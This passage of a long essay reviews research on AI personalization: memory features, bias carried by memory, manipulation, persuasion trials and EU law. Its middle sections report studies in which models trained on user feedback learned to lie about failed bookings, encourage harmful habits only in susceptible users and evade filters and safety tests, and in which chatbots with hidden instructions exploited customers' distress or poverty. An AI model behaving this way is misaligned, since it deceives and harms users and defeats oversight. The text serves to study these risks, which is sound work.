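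Only 84 of these memories, or 4%, followed a message with words such as "remember" or "save". ChatGPT created the other 96% without such a prompt. A search for these words can miss requests phrased differently, so users may have asked somewhat more often, but ChatGPT probably still created the great majority of memories without being asked.

According to Dash and colleagues, OpenAI's rules let ChatGPT save useful information without being asked, but it may save sensitive information such as race, religion or health only if the user explicitly asks. About 7% of the memories nevertheless contained data in the law's specially protected categories, most often about health. That is roughly 144 memories, and users had requested only 84, so ChatGPT must have stored many of the sensitive ones without a request. The 7% is a rough figure because a language model classified the memories, and it agreed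 with human annotators only 74% of the time on average.

About half of the memories (52%) described a user's state of mind, such as a fear of failure or a wish to change careers. Nearly three quarters of these recorded something the user wanted. Personalization needs this kind of evidence about an individual. But 28% of the memories contained personal data, often a name or a detail of the person's economic, social or cultural identity. The stored memories therefore support both individual personalization and group conditioning.

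Dash and colleagues report that 84% of the memories came directly from what users had written. They measured this by the share of a memory's words that appeared anywhere in the user's history, which includes common words that would appear there anyway. A language model's ratings of how well each user's history supported the memories are more informative. The model classified 77% as direct statements or paraphrases, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as having weak or no support. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. Some of the unsupported memories may have come from uploaded files, which the rating model didn't have access to.

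The guess about Nirvana is harmless and probably correct. A similar inference about religion or politics could matter more, because a memory can shape answers long after the user has forgotten the message that prompted it. These records don't show how the memories affected ChatGPT's answers. In the small test in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, statements from memory moved answers closer to the group centroid, but it was unclear whether they also made the answers more accurate.

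The researchers also trained models to rewrite requests so that they reveal less about the user. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a general question about strategies for quitting. This protects the user's privacy but also removes the evidence that would let a system adapt to her.

### What a new user gets

A new ChatGPT user has no stored memories, so her first answers come from the default, apart from anything the model infers from her request. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (Karadal and Keküllüoğlu, 2025) describes how ChatGPT personalized its answers at the time of the study. Users could write custom instructions that applied to every conversation, and ChatGPT could also draw on saved memories and insights from past chats. Memory was on unless the user turned it off, and OpenAI's help pages didn't explain how the system selected information from past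 chats.

The researchers opened three new accounts to test what memory does. They gave one account Republican views on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes, and another the opposite views. They turned memory off in the third and used it for custom instructions and for a neutral user who stated no views.

At first ChatGPT saved nothing, even after the researchers had repeated the statements ten times. On the Democratic account, it saved a memory about abortion only after an eight-message discussion, then saved the user's support for diversity programmes after a single sentence. A new user would find it hard to predict when personalization will replace the default.

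The researchers then asked eight questions on other subjects, and the answers still matched each user's apparent political side. Answers for users with Republican views covered the economy and local matters more, while those for users with Democratic views covered democracy and global matters more. Custom instructions and memory had similar effects. The neutral user's answers most resembled those for a user whose custom instructions expressed Democratic views, so the default seems to have been closer to the Democratic side.

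This was a small test of a model from 2024, with one account per set of memories, and some of the differences in wording were random. It also left out people with mixed views. ChatGPT had four of a user's opinions in memory, all typical of one party, and its answers to other questions followed that party's outlook. Someone who supports both gun rights and legal abortion would give it conflicting signals. Liu and colleagues' survey estimate for incongruous personas suggests that such users are common.

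### Prejudice in long-term memory

Memory can also preserve a user's prejudices and affect how the system treats other people. In *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 exchanges between a user and an assistant with memory. In up to 30% of the exchanges, they rewrote an ordinary question to include a biased remark, such as a complaint that blamed a setback on some group. Every 20 exchanges, they asked the assistant to score people who differed in only one trait, for example to set a salary level or judge whether someone would repay a loan. They tested six models with three memory systems.

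Their measure of bias is the standard deviation of different groups' average scores, on a scale from 0 to 100. With one memory system, this measure rose by 5.65 points for the model DeepSeek-V3.1 after 80 exchanges. If four groups had started out equal, that rise could mean that one now scored 13 points below the other three. Biased remarks about one trait also tended to increase bias about others. The measure rose in about 70% of such combinations, though chance alone could produce a rise in about half.

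The scores of GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash stayed fairly flat, which supports Ma and colleagues' conclusion that commercial models resisted the bias better than open ones. But with one of the memory systems, the bias of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3 rose by 2.43 points, slightly more than DeepSeek's 2.31. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, resisted the bias better than the larger open models. The researchers attribute this to its weaker ability to learn from context, which would also make it worse at learning a user's legitimate preferences.

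A fixed instruction to ignore biased history helped only a little. A second model, which had no access to the long-term memory, did better by inspecting each memory the assistant retrieved and attaching a warning to any that seemed biased. This cut the rise in bias by 43% to 55% when DeepSeek was the inspector, but the bias sometimes grew with the small Llama model.

The researchers put the prejudice there deliberately, and far more often than most users would express it. The experiment shows that memory can carry bias into later decisions, but not how often this happens. The harm also differs from that of inaccurate personalization, because a prejudiced user might be satisfied with an assistant that had absorbed his views while the people it assessed for him were harmed.

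### Different treatment and unwanted treatment

First-person audits compare answers, so they can show that a name or a dialect changed a model's advice, but not whether the user would have wanted the change. To avoid this problem, Tonneau and colleagues chose questions whose correct answer doesn't depend on race or gender, such as whether an employer is breaking the law by not paying overtime. Ambilduke and colleagues instead approve of adaptation only when someone has asked for it.

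Many ordinary requests fit neither solution. Abeliuk and colleagues give the example of a user who mentions being vice president of strategy at a consulting firm. The title signals high status, but it is also useful context for career advice. Giving everyone the same answer would remove a helpful adaptation along with any undeserved deference. To separate the two, researchers could show real users one answer that reflects the cue and one that doesn't, without saying which is which, and let them choose.

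Most of these studies also varied or reported one trait at a time. Weeber and colleagues say testing all combinations would have taken too much computing power. Combining their three genders, four ethnic groups and three age bands would have made 36 personas instead of ten.

Abeliuk and colleagues gave three models the same Spanish requests for advice under Chilean names that signal both gender and social class. The names had small effects overall, but advice about employment differed by class. GPT-4o mini's answers were more positive, by 0.48 standard deviations, and had more complex sentences when the name was high-status.

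Separating women from men revealed two patterns that an audit of class alone would have missed. The difference in sentence complexity was 0.69 standard deviations for men, compared with 0.33 for everyone together, and was not significant for women. A language model rated answers to women with high-status names as more helpful than answers to women with low-status names, but its ratings showed no such difference for men.

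These findings are tentative. The researchers measured many outcomes in nine subject areas and did not correct for all the comparisons together, so some differences probably arose by chance. The direction of the differences also depended on the model. Qwen-2.5 used a more positive tone toward low-status names, while the newer Qwen-3.6 showed no significant difference in tone.

A larger test could use the data that Tonneau and colleagues have published, without new prompts. They report results for race and gender separately, but each name they used signals both, as do many of their chat histories and explicit labels. Other researchers could therefore compare the answers given to Black women, Black men, White women and White men.

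## Experiments on manipulation by personalized systems

The case for personalization assumes that a user's preferences are fixed and that satisfying them is good for her. But a system trained to win her approval can also do so by changing what she approves of, for instance by making her dependent on its advice, or by finding a weakness that leads her to approve of something harmful. A detailed profile shows which weakness to use, though a single revealing message may be enough.

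### Persuasion, sycophancy and manipulation

An example in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) helps to separate persuasion from sycophancy. An airline customer asks a chatbot whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher, and mentions that money is extremely tight. A chatbot that argued for the voucher because it arrives sooner would be trying to persuade her on the merits. If she had said she was leaning toward the voucher, and the chatbot praised her choice to please her, that would be sycophancy.

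In the example, the airline has secretly instructed the chatbot to promote the voucher, and the chatbot cites the customer's lack of money as the reason to take it. Without the instruction, the same model recommended the refund all 20 times. This is manipulation because the chatbot uses her financial difficulty to pressure her toward a choice that worsens it.

Sycophancy, persuasion and manipulation can overlap, since flattery is also a way to manipulate someone. But sycophancy doesn't require the system to gain anything from the particular user, as when training on a group's survey answers changed how models judged unrelated quarrels. Persuasion isn't necessarily harmful. Cases are hard when a true and relevant fact about the user, such as her budget, could be used either to give her a reason or to manipulate her.

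### How training can single out a few users

Suppose 98 of every 100 users approve of honest advice 80% of the time and harmful flattery 40% of the time. The other two approve of honest advice 40% of the time and harmful flattery 90% of the time.

| What the system does | Average approval | Users who get harmful flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone honest advice | 79.2% | 0% |
| Flatters everyone | 41.0% | 100% |
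| Flatters only the two susceptible users | 80.2% | 2% |

If a system can tell users apart, it scores highest by harming the two users. Otherwise, it should be honest with everybody. The harm can occur without anyone intending it, and a developer who tracked only average approval would see a small improvement.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) first showed this happening in simulations. The researchers took a small Llama model that had already received safety training and had it talk with simulated users, whose thumbs-up or thumbs-down came from another language model. They trained it on the conversations with especially good and especially bad ratings, then repeated the process with new conversations.

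At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour in some way. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that failed. The user couldn't see the failure, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users wanted encouragement for things like drug use or violence, and the model learned to give it. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

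Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by dividing the users into two groups. Some users had background notes implying that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded it for encouraging harmful habits. The notes described the rest as independent, and these users rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while advising everyone else properly. The same thing happened when other differences, rather than signs of gullibility, distinguished the two groups.

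This contrasts with the experiments on rare tastes, in which personalized reward models often neglected users who made up 15% of the population. One reason may be that the notes gave the model a clear and consistent cue. Another may be the training method. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, explain that each round used only the ten best-rated and ten worst-rated of 160 conversations. With 2% of users susceptible, about three of the 160 conversations would involve them, but a harmful reply that one of these users rated highly could easily be among the top ten. Training on only the extremes can therefore amplify a rare reaction that would have little effect if the training used averages.

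### Why tests and remedies failed

Williams and colleagues ran the trained models on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Models that had learned to exploit users often scored about the same as before training. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original. This is unsurprising because the model misbehaved only when given cues like those in the notes, which standard test questions do not contain.

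The researchers tried two main remedies. The first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up to 75% of the data, the harmful behaviour fell only slightly. But the models did better on the safety tests, so a developer might have concluded that the remedy had worked.

The second approach used another language model to remove problematic conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model instead learned to talk users out of travelling, for instance by raising doubts about the weather. The filter was less likely to catch this tactic.

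These results show what such training can produce, but not how often it happens in real products. Williams and colleagues used only simulated users and acknowledge that one of their settings was unrealistic. They also trained one model on many users' ratings, and they expect the problem to be worse if each user has a separately trained model. This seems plausible, because a single susceptible user would then supply all of that model's feedback.

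To test how far the finding extends, Eshuijs and colleagues trained 11 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, in three of the original settings. They added non-susceptible users to settings that had none, and half of the users in each setting were susceptible. In the therapy setting, larger models treated the two kinds of user more alike, with a correlation of −0.84 between a model's size and how much more harmfully it treated susceptible users. In the other two settings, this difference in treatment grew with model size. The correlation was +0.81 when users asked a general chatbot for advice about a risky step and +0.72 when they asked about politics.

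Two features explained most of the reversal between the therapy and advice settings. Telling larger models that they were therapists made them more cautious. In the advice setting, models had to recognize susceptible users by how strongly their messages sought approval, and larger models were better at detecting and exploiting this tone. Removing a written profile wouldn't prevent this harmful form of implicit personalization.

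In the therapy setting, two models with about 7 billion weights and no safety training exploited susceptible users far more than safety-trained models of the same size. But neither a model's size nor its initial behaviour reliably showed how it would respond to further training. Three models of different sizes all began without exploiting susceptible users, and one of them later became worse than two smaller models. Most existing safety tests didn't predict exploitation. A sycophancy test strongly predicted it in the advice setting, where the cue was seeking approval, but not in the therapy setting. All 11 models were small and are now old, so the correlations with size may not hold for current systems.

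### Using what a customer reveals

A system can also manipulate a user without having learned to do so from her approval. Jiang and colleagues studied chatbots given a business goal by the company that deployed them. They wrote 540 everyday choices between two options and recorded which option each of 15 models preferred on its own. They then gave each model a hidden instruction to promote the other option.

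Each customer's message disclosed one difficulty (distress, lack of money, lack of knowledge, or having nobody to ask) or stated the opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now." The researchers counted how often a reply used that statement as a reason or as pressure to accept the company's option. If $e$ is the share of such replies, their measure of targeting is

$$
\tau = (e_{\text{goal, difficulty}} - e_{\text{no goal, difficulty}}) - (e_{\text{goal, opposite}} - e_{\text{no goal, opposite}}).
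$$

The measure is positive if the goal leads the model to exploit a difficulty more than it exploits the opposite statement. A model that exploited "you have plenty of money" as often as "you are short of money" would score zero, however much it pressured the user.

Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the company's option when told to, and 12 exploited customers' distress or lack of money to do it. In the nine open models, this instruction increased exploitation by 6.7 percentage points more for distressed customers than for calm ones. For customers short of money, the difference was 10.4 points. Whether a customer had anybody to ask made no difference, and the models used a customer's claim to be knowledgeable slightly more often than an admission of ignorance.

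The newest model isn't always the safest. The newest Gemini model tested had effects of 19.4 points for distress and 21.6 for lack of money. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini exploited users who lacked money less than users who had it, and GPT-6.1-sol promoted the company's option in at most 2.1% of replies. Developers can therefore largely prevent this behaviour.

The experiment measured what the chatbots wrote and did not test whether customers followed the advice. In another experiment, cited by Jiang and colleagues, Sabour and colleagues gave people advisers based on GPT-4o with a hidden aim. The odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, although people still rated the advisers as helpful. If that is typical, a user's satisfaction is poor evidence that an assistant has treated her fairly.

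### Assistants that share the user's opinions

Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, also found a difference between liking an assistant and being influenced by it. They recruited 1,000 people in Britain, measured their extroversion, and asked their opinion on one of five motions, such as higher taxes for the rich. Each person then discussed the motion with GPT-5 for three to five minutes. They randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the motion and to behave like an extrovert or an introvert.

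The table shows how strongly a match between the person and the model predicted the person's ratings, on a standardized scale where 0 means no relation.

| Rating | Matching opinion | Matching personality |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.218 | −0.069 |
| Competence | 0.19 | −0.06 |
| Satisfaction | 0.156 | −0.045 |

People found a model warmer, more persuasive and more trustworthy when it shared their opinion. Matching the model's personality to the user's did not help, and introverts trusted the introverted model less than extroverts did. A developer who optimized for satisfaction could therefore end up with an assistant that agrees with its users, even if the developer only meant to suit their personalities.

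But people's opinions moved further toward the model's position when it disagreed with them. Part of this may be a statistical artefact, because someone who gives an unusually strong answer before the conversation will tend to give a milder one afterwards, whatever the model says. This makes a disagreeing model look more persuasive and an agreeing one less so. An agreeing model also has less room to move a person's opinion.

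The study didn't test whether people who trust an agreeable assistant later follow it on another subject. Such trust would be a likelier route to manipulation than persuading people of something they already believe. But trust may not lead to action. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes recent experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed people's trust and empathy without consistently changing what they gave to charity.

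### Whether personal information makes AI more persuasive

The best-known result in favour of personalization comes from a study in which 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another person. According to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4 with personal information about its opponent succeeded 64.4% of the time. Its odds of persuading someone were 81.2% higher than those of a human debater without such information. The two figures probably express the same result, since odds of 1.812 to 1 equal a 64.4% chance.

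The comparison is between GPT-4 with personal information about its opponent and a human without such information. GPT-4 might have done well even without it, so to isolate the effect of personal information, researchers have to compare the same model with and without it.

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) report much larger trials, with 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. They personalized arguments to people's demographic traits or initial opinions through instructions in the prompt, further training and personalized reward models. Personalization had only a small effect compared with other changes to the models' training and prompting. In *Study reveals 'levers' driving the political persuasiveness of AI chatbots*, a summary for the publisher of *Science*, Beckwith also says personalization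 was not a dominant factor.

Differences in design can explain much of the disagreement between trials. Age and gender are weak predictors of one person's views, so a message based on them can't be much better tailored than a generic one. Users also reveal their views to a generic chatbot during the conversation, which makes it less useful to supply that information in advance. Personal details should matter more in a single written message, which can't be adjusted in response to the reader. The studies by Matz and colleagues that favoured personalization used such messages and matched them to psychological profiles. Some of their outcomes were ratings of how persuasive a message seemed, and Eder and colleagues' results suggest that such ratings are a poor guide to actual change.

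*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested personalized appeals for donations. Correctly personalized messages raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in another. Messages personalized to the wrong kind of person consistently did worse than generic ones.

A profile may matter even less if AI persuades mainly by supplying information. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with people, including elite debaters. AI moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did. When the researchers limited AI to messages of human length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters. This suggests much of its advantage came from how much it could say.

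People may use an assistant for years, much longer than a political debate lasts. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat longer use. For five days, 992 people talked with a chatbot about their personal relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. The chatbot had information from earlier conversations in one group, a summary of a long questionnaire in another, and no personal information from outside the day's conversation in a third.

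People felt closer to the chatbot over the five days, but personalization made almost no difference. Compared with no personalization, the standardized difference in closeness was 0.03 with memory and 0.08 with the questionnaire, where 0.2 is conventionally considered small. In a separate task, people with personalized chatbots did not accept significantly more impossible suggestions. The study was designed to detect effects of about 0.3, so it could have missed smaller ones.

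Some exploratory results suggest a risk. People whose chatbot had a memory accepted more plausible suggestions (a difference of 0.17), and the amount of personal information they disclosed grew faster from day to day. The more they disclose, the more detailed their profiles become. But the researchers examined many outcomes and didn't correct these tests for chance findings.

In the first session, people in both personalized groups reported being less willing to follow the chatbot's advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know too much puts people off, but the memory group's chatbot had no memories to draw on that day. It already had instructions to personalize its answers, so the way it answered is a more likely cause.

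None of these chatbots had the task of exploiting the user, and most of the persuasion trials used broad facts about the user rather than a history of what had worked on them before. The small effects are therefore good evidence that a few demographic facts don't make AI far more persuasive, but much weaker evidence about a system that has learned over months when a particular person gives in.

### Users at rare intersections

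Someone at a rare intersection might be safer from personalized manipulation because systems make wrong predictions about her. The donation experiments support this, because appeals backfired when they were tailored to the wrong kind of person. Personalized reward models also had trouble with rare combinations of tastes. A manipulator who relied on a group profile would probably fail with her more often.

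But a system can exploit someone without understanding everything about her. One sentence about money was enough for most of the models that Jiang and colleagues tested. A system that has misjudged her politics, religion and taste in humour could still detect that she is frightened, and her unusual background would then offer little protection.

It could also make the harm harder to notice, since an audit will include few people like her. Suppose an assistant exploits users in 5% of conversations overall, but in 20% of those with members of an intersectional group that makes up 1% of users. In a random sample of 1,000 conversations, the assistant would exploit a member of that group in about two. Even if the group faced no extra risk, about one sample in eleven would include at least two such cases by chance, so an auditor couldn't conclude much.

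Jiang and colleagues found a related weakness in automatic detectors, which they trained to distinguish replies that exploited a customer's situation from ordinary sales talk. On a measure where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect, the detectors scored 84.0% when the training examples covered all four difficulties, but 73.0% on a difficulty they hadn't seen in training. A vulnerability that only a few people have is unlikely to be among the training examples.

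No available data show whether people at rare intersections are more or less exposed overall. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments come closest to measuring exposure across groups. AI was significantly more persuasive than humans in 45 of 49 subgroups, which came from dividing people in 14 ways. Its advantage clearly varied only with people's initial opinion and their knowledge of the issue. These results suggest that exposure is widespread, but the comparison measures AI's advantage over human persuaders, and the subgroups did not combine traits.

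The customers in Jiang and colleagues' study each disclosed one difficulty, and Williams and colleagues defined susceptible users by personality. A useful next experiment would have customers disclose two difficulties at once and compare the effect with the sum of the separate effects. Researchers could then repeat the test with customers from different intersectional groups. The test measures the model's replies, so they would not need to recruit members of rare groups, but they would need real participants to learn whether the manipulation works.

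### The European ban on exploiting vulnerabilities

The European Union's AI Act defines one of its protections against manipulation partly by group. Article 5(1)(b), which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of a person or a specific group "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies if the system's aim or effect is to materially distort the affected person's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

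A regulator therefore doesn't have to show that a whole group suffered, a rule that would have helped the plaintiffs in cases like *Moore*. But the person's weakness must come from something on the list. In its guidelines on prohibited practices, also from February 2025, the European Commission interprets a "specific" situation as a legal status or membership of a vulnerable social or economic group. A characteristic unique to one individual doesn't qualify. Under the guidelines, temporary unemployment or heavy debt may count, but loneliness doesn't, because anybody can experience it.

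On this reading, the ban could cover a chatbot that exploited a customer's serious money problems. It probably wouldn't cover one that exploited her isolation, unless this resulted from her age or a disability. It also usually wouldn't cover the exploitation of ordinary distress, gullibility or a habit of giving in late at night. These are the weaknesses that individual personalization is best able to discover. The loss of $270 on a refund might also not count as significant harm, although the Act recognizes harm that accumulates over time.

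The list covers some intersections better than others. Someone whose vulnerability comes from being both old and poor can rely on either ground. Sex isn't on the list, and ethnic and religious minorities appear only in an accompanying recital, as examples of people in a specific social situation. A vulnerability particular to women in one minority would probably have to qualify as a social situation, and it is uncertain how regulators or courts would treat it.

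Article 5(1)(a) partly fills the gap. It bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, again if they cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It isn't limited to listed vulnerable groups, so it can protect a person with a weakness that nobody else shares. According to the guidelines, a system may learn manipulative techniques without anyone intending it, for instance by gaming human feedback, as the models in the simulations did. But a regulator must prove that the technique was manipulative or deceptive, which is harder if the assistant only mentioned a true fact when the user was likely to give in.

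Proving this doesn't always require a comparison group. Jiang and colleagues traced the voucher advice to the hidden instruction by running the same model on the same request without that instruction. A regulator with access to a company's system could do the same for a single complainant. If the system had learned in training to exploit her, there would be no instruction to remove, but the regulator could repeat her request with the sensitive part of her profile deleted and see whether the advice changed.

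## What happens to shared norms and group complaints

A regulator can check how an assistant treated one complainant, but only after someone complains, and a user who sees only her own answers may have no reason to. In an invented case, Leila's father has died, and her family expects daughters to leave the land to their brothers, though the law gives her the same share as each brother. She would like to sell her share and train as a nurse, but she doesn't want to lose her family, so she asks an assistant what to do.

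Leila could lose three things to personalization. The first is common rules of conduct, which would forbid the assistant from leaving out her legal right because it has learned that she values family harmony, while telling other users about theirs. The second is some common experience with other users, which she would need in order to compare answers and find out whether the assistant had broken such a rule. The third is a collective say over what an assistant must tell everybody, which she and other women in her position might also want. Keeping one of these does not guarantee the others, since an assistant could follow strict common rules that a company wrote without asking anyone.

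### Personalization within common limits

Gârbacea sets out and then answers the objection that personalization makes AI harder to predict and regulate. Pooled preferences give an assistant one standard of behaviour, so people know what to expect and regulators can hold the developer to account. If every user gets a differently behaving model, there may be billions of systems to audit, each with its own failures.

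Gârbacea replies that this is a false choice, because developers can use bounded personalization, which allows variation only within limits that are the same for every user. Style may vary because it mainly affects the user, but standards for accuracy, safety and harm to others may not. Gârbacea adds that today's pooled systems already behave inconsistently, and the audits of names and dialects support this. A single standard also harms public debate. Gârbacea cites research in which nearly 70% more essays stayed neutral on contested questions after people had used a language model extensively.

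The reply works well for part of Leila's case, which shows that common rules can survive personalization. Every user in her legal position should get the same correct account of the law, but the assistant can be as gentle or blunt as she likes. Whether she should press her claim is a question about values, and Gârbacea would personalize the answer only with safeguards.

The line is hard to draw. Gârbacea counts emphasis among the things that may vary, but an assistant could write four paragraphs about family harmony and mention the law only in the last sentence. Leila might then miss the statement she needed, even though every statement was accurate. A useful limit would have to specify what an answer must make prominent. Leila's decision also affects other people. If she gives up her share, her younger sisters may find it harder to claim theirs.

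A stated limit also has to hold in practice, and training on individual choices sometimes weakened safety behaviour that no user had asked to change.

### Who sets the limits

The idea is older than Gârbacea's paper. In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (2024), Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues note that a few developers and researchers usually dictate how models should behave, which risks excluding some groups. Personalization could spread that power more widely, but it needs bounds. Kirk and colleagues' 2023 preprint, *Personalisation within bounds*, proposes three tiers, in which national or supranational bodies set the outer limits, organizations set further limits inside them, and users personalize within what remains.

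Somebody still has to decide where each limit lies. Gârbacea suggests open deliberation and a process that people can contest, as in legal systems. But Gârbacea's case against pooling relies partly on Arrow's theorem, which proves that no method of combining people's rankings into a collective one can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Gârbacea draws the looser lesson that no way of combining conflicting preferences is neutral. That lesson also applies to setting a common limit, which combines conflicting preferences too. Bounded personalization leaves fewer questions on which somebody has to lose, but these are likely to be the most important ones.

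Groups can disappear at this stage, as they do in a reward model. In the P-and-Q example, suppose P and Q each send a delegate to a panel, and each delegate votes for what most of their group wants. Both vote for X, and nobody represents the eight people in the overlap who want Y. In Leila's case, her community's representatives might mostly be men, while women's representatives might mostly come from families in which daughters routinely inherit. Both groups of representatives could report their own group's view honestly without asking how a woman can claim her share without losing her family.

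*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) proposes spreading oversight among many legitimate bodies and letting communities customize their assistants. It distinguishes guidance that users have consented to from guidance that others impose. That distinction protects Leila if she herself consents, but if her community consents on her behalf, its leaders could choose an assistant that discourages daughters from making claims. An outer limit based on national law would help her because the law is on her side, but it would work against her in a country whose law favoured sons.

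Personalization may also weaken the pressure to improve the default rules, because someone who dislikes them can change her own settings instead of campaigning for better ones. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) warns that sophisticated personalization may mainly benefit people who are good with technology. If so, those who remain with the default may be the least able to get it changed. It is uncertain how much users would lose, because they can all complain about the same default now but have little formal say over it.

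### A custom against a personal wish

*Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) measures how models handle part of Leila's problem. It uses 6,640 social situations from two existing collections, one about etiquette and one drawn from Wikipedia. For each situation, GPT-4o wrote a personal preference that conflicted with the local custom. In one, an American woman visiting a family in Afghanistan is about to go out with them. She can cover her hair with a hijab, as custom expects, or wear only a loose scarf around her neck.

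The researchers created 318,720 scenarios by varying the countries, ages and genders of the two people involved. Six models then chose between the custom and the preference, and neither choice counted as correct. The table shows how often each model chose the preference, first by collection and then in a separate test with and without the people's age and gender.

| Model | Etiquette collection | Wikipedia collection | No age or gender | Age and gender given |
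|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.8% | 34.2% | 78.2% | 74.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28.3% | 28.3% | 37.6% | 36.1% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 20.7% | 3.2% | 21.1% | 24.6% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 8.4% | 12.6% | 19.3% | 18.9% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 2.1% | 23.8% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Llama chose the preference between 34% and 78% of the time, and DeepSeek between 2% and 24%, so a single rate doesn't describe a model well. GPT-5.4-mini's figures for the two collections are identical to two decimal places, which may be a copying error. Still, Llama chose the preference most often in every column and Mistral almost never did, so users with the same wish could get opposite advice from different products.

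Some of the choices are hard to defend as respect for culture. In scenarios where both people wanted to depart from the custom, larger versions of the open models chose the preference over the custom only 26.2% of the time on average. The models also chose strong preferences, such as those about health, safety or privacy, about as often as minor ones about convenience (23.5% versus 24.4% of the time). The researchers sorted preferences by keywords, so these categories are rough, but the result is worrying for someone whose training as a nurse depends on the answer.

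Country affected the choice far more than age or gender. The average rate ranged from 2.7% to 35.2% depending on where the scene took place. Younger people got their way 1.4 percentage points more often than older ones, and women 0.8 points more often than men. Llama set custom aside most often in Australia, Brazil, New Zealand, Canada and the United States, and least often in Bangladesh, South Sudan, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and Saudi Arabia. Part of the difference between countries may come from the customs themselves, since scenarios for some countries involve religion or ritual more often. Local people also got their way less often (12.2%) than foreigners (up to 16.7%). Leila is a local in this sense, so a model might hold her to her family's custom more strictly than it would a visitor.

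The average gap between women and men is small, but gaps in particular countries could be larger and partly cancel out in the average. Borah and colleagues acknowledge that they left out religion, class, race and caste, and call for tests of how several identities interact.

Borah and colleagues also asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States about 63 of the situations. Each person said what they would do and what others would consider appropriate. In Brazil, 42% of answers about the person's own behaviour favoured the preference, compared with 30% of answers about what was appropriate. In South Africa, the figures were 34% and 41%. People agreed least when they judged situations in their own country. The researchers take this as evidence of disagreement within cultures. But the instructions identified which option followed the local expectation, and people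 who knew nothing else about a country may have relied on that.

Either way, the models were poor at recognizing which situations people disagreed about. The variation in their answers across simulated participants correlated only weakly with human disagreement, at most 0.24. An assistant that tells Leila what "her culture" expects may therefore present a disputed custom as settled. Because the test only offers a choice between custom and preference, it doesn't show whether the assistant would also tell her about the law.

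### How personal assistants could change the norms themselves

Customs change when enough people depart from them, and assistants could affect how quickly that happens. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) studies this with equations and simulations of a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. The results describe a model, not an observed society.

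Each user has a set of values $V$, written as a list of numbers, and the assistant has an estimate of them, $M$. A third list, $E$, contains the values that would serve the user best under present conditions. Some entries in $E$ are the same for everybody and others are specific to a local group. At each step, the values and the estimate change as follows, apart from small random movements:

$$
\begin{aligned}
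\Delta V &= \alpha(M-V) + w_{\text{learn}}(E-V) + w_{\text{soc}}(\bar V_{\text{neighbours}}-V),\\
\Delta M &= \lambda(V-M).
\end{aligned}
$$

The assistant pulls the user toward its estimate of her with strength $\alpha$. Experience pulls her toward $E$ with strength $w_{\text{learn}}$, and her friends and neighbours pull her toward their average with strength $w_{\text{soc}}$. The assistant updates its estimate at rate $\lambda$.

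Because the estimate comes from her past, it trails behind her whenever she changes. If $E$ moves at a constant speed, a single user ends up behind it by

$$
\frac{1}{w_{\text{learn}}}\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)
$$

steps. With the paper's usual settings, where $w_{\text{learn}}$ is 0.05 and both $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are 0.1, the delay is 40 steps. Without the assistant's influence it would be 20. Leila might be coming round to the idea that the land is partly hers while her assistant keeps appealing to what she used to think.

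Individual delays compound if institutions follow public opinion. Suppose that conditions would move at speed $v$ on their own, but people's average values also pull on them with strength $\kappa$. The speed then falls to

$$
\frac{v}{1+\dfrac{\kappa}{w_{\text{learn}}}\left(1+\dfrac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)}.
$$

If $\kappa$ equals $w_{\text{learn}}$, norms move at half of $v$ without the assistants' influence and at a third of $v$ with it. Users hold back the institutions, which then give users less reason to change. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation". In networks where a few people have very many connections, outdated estimates of those people delay everyone else disproportionately.

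One remedy in the model is for assistants to update faster and to pull less while a user is adapting. Another might seem to be for developers to give every assistant the same central values, but this creates a different problem. Let $C$ stand for those values, and let $w_{\text{const}}$ be the strength with which they pull on the assistant's estimate. The user then feels a permanent pull toward $C$ of strength

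$$
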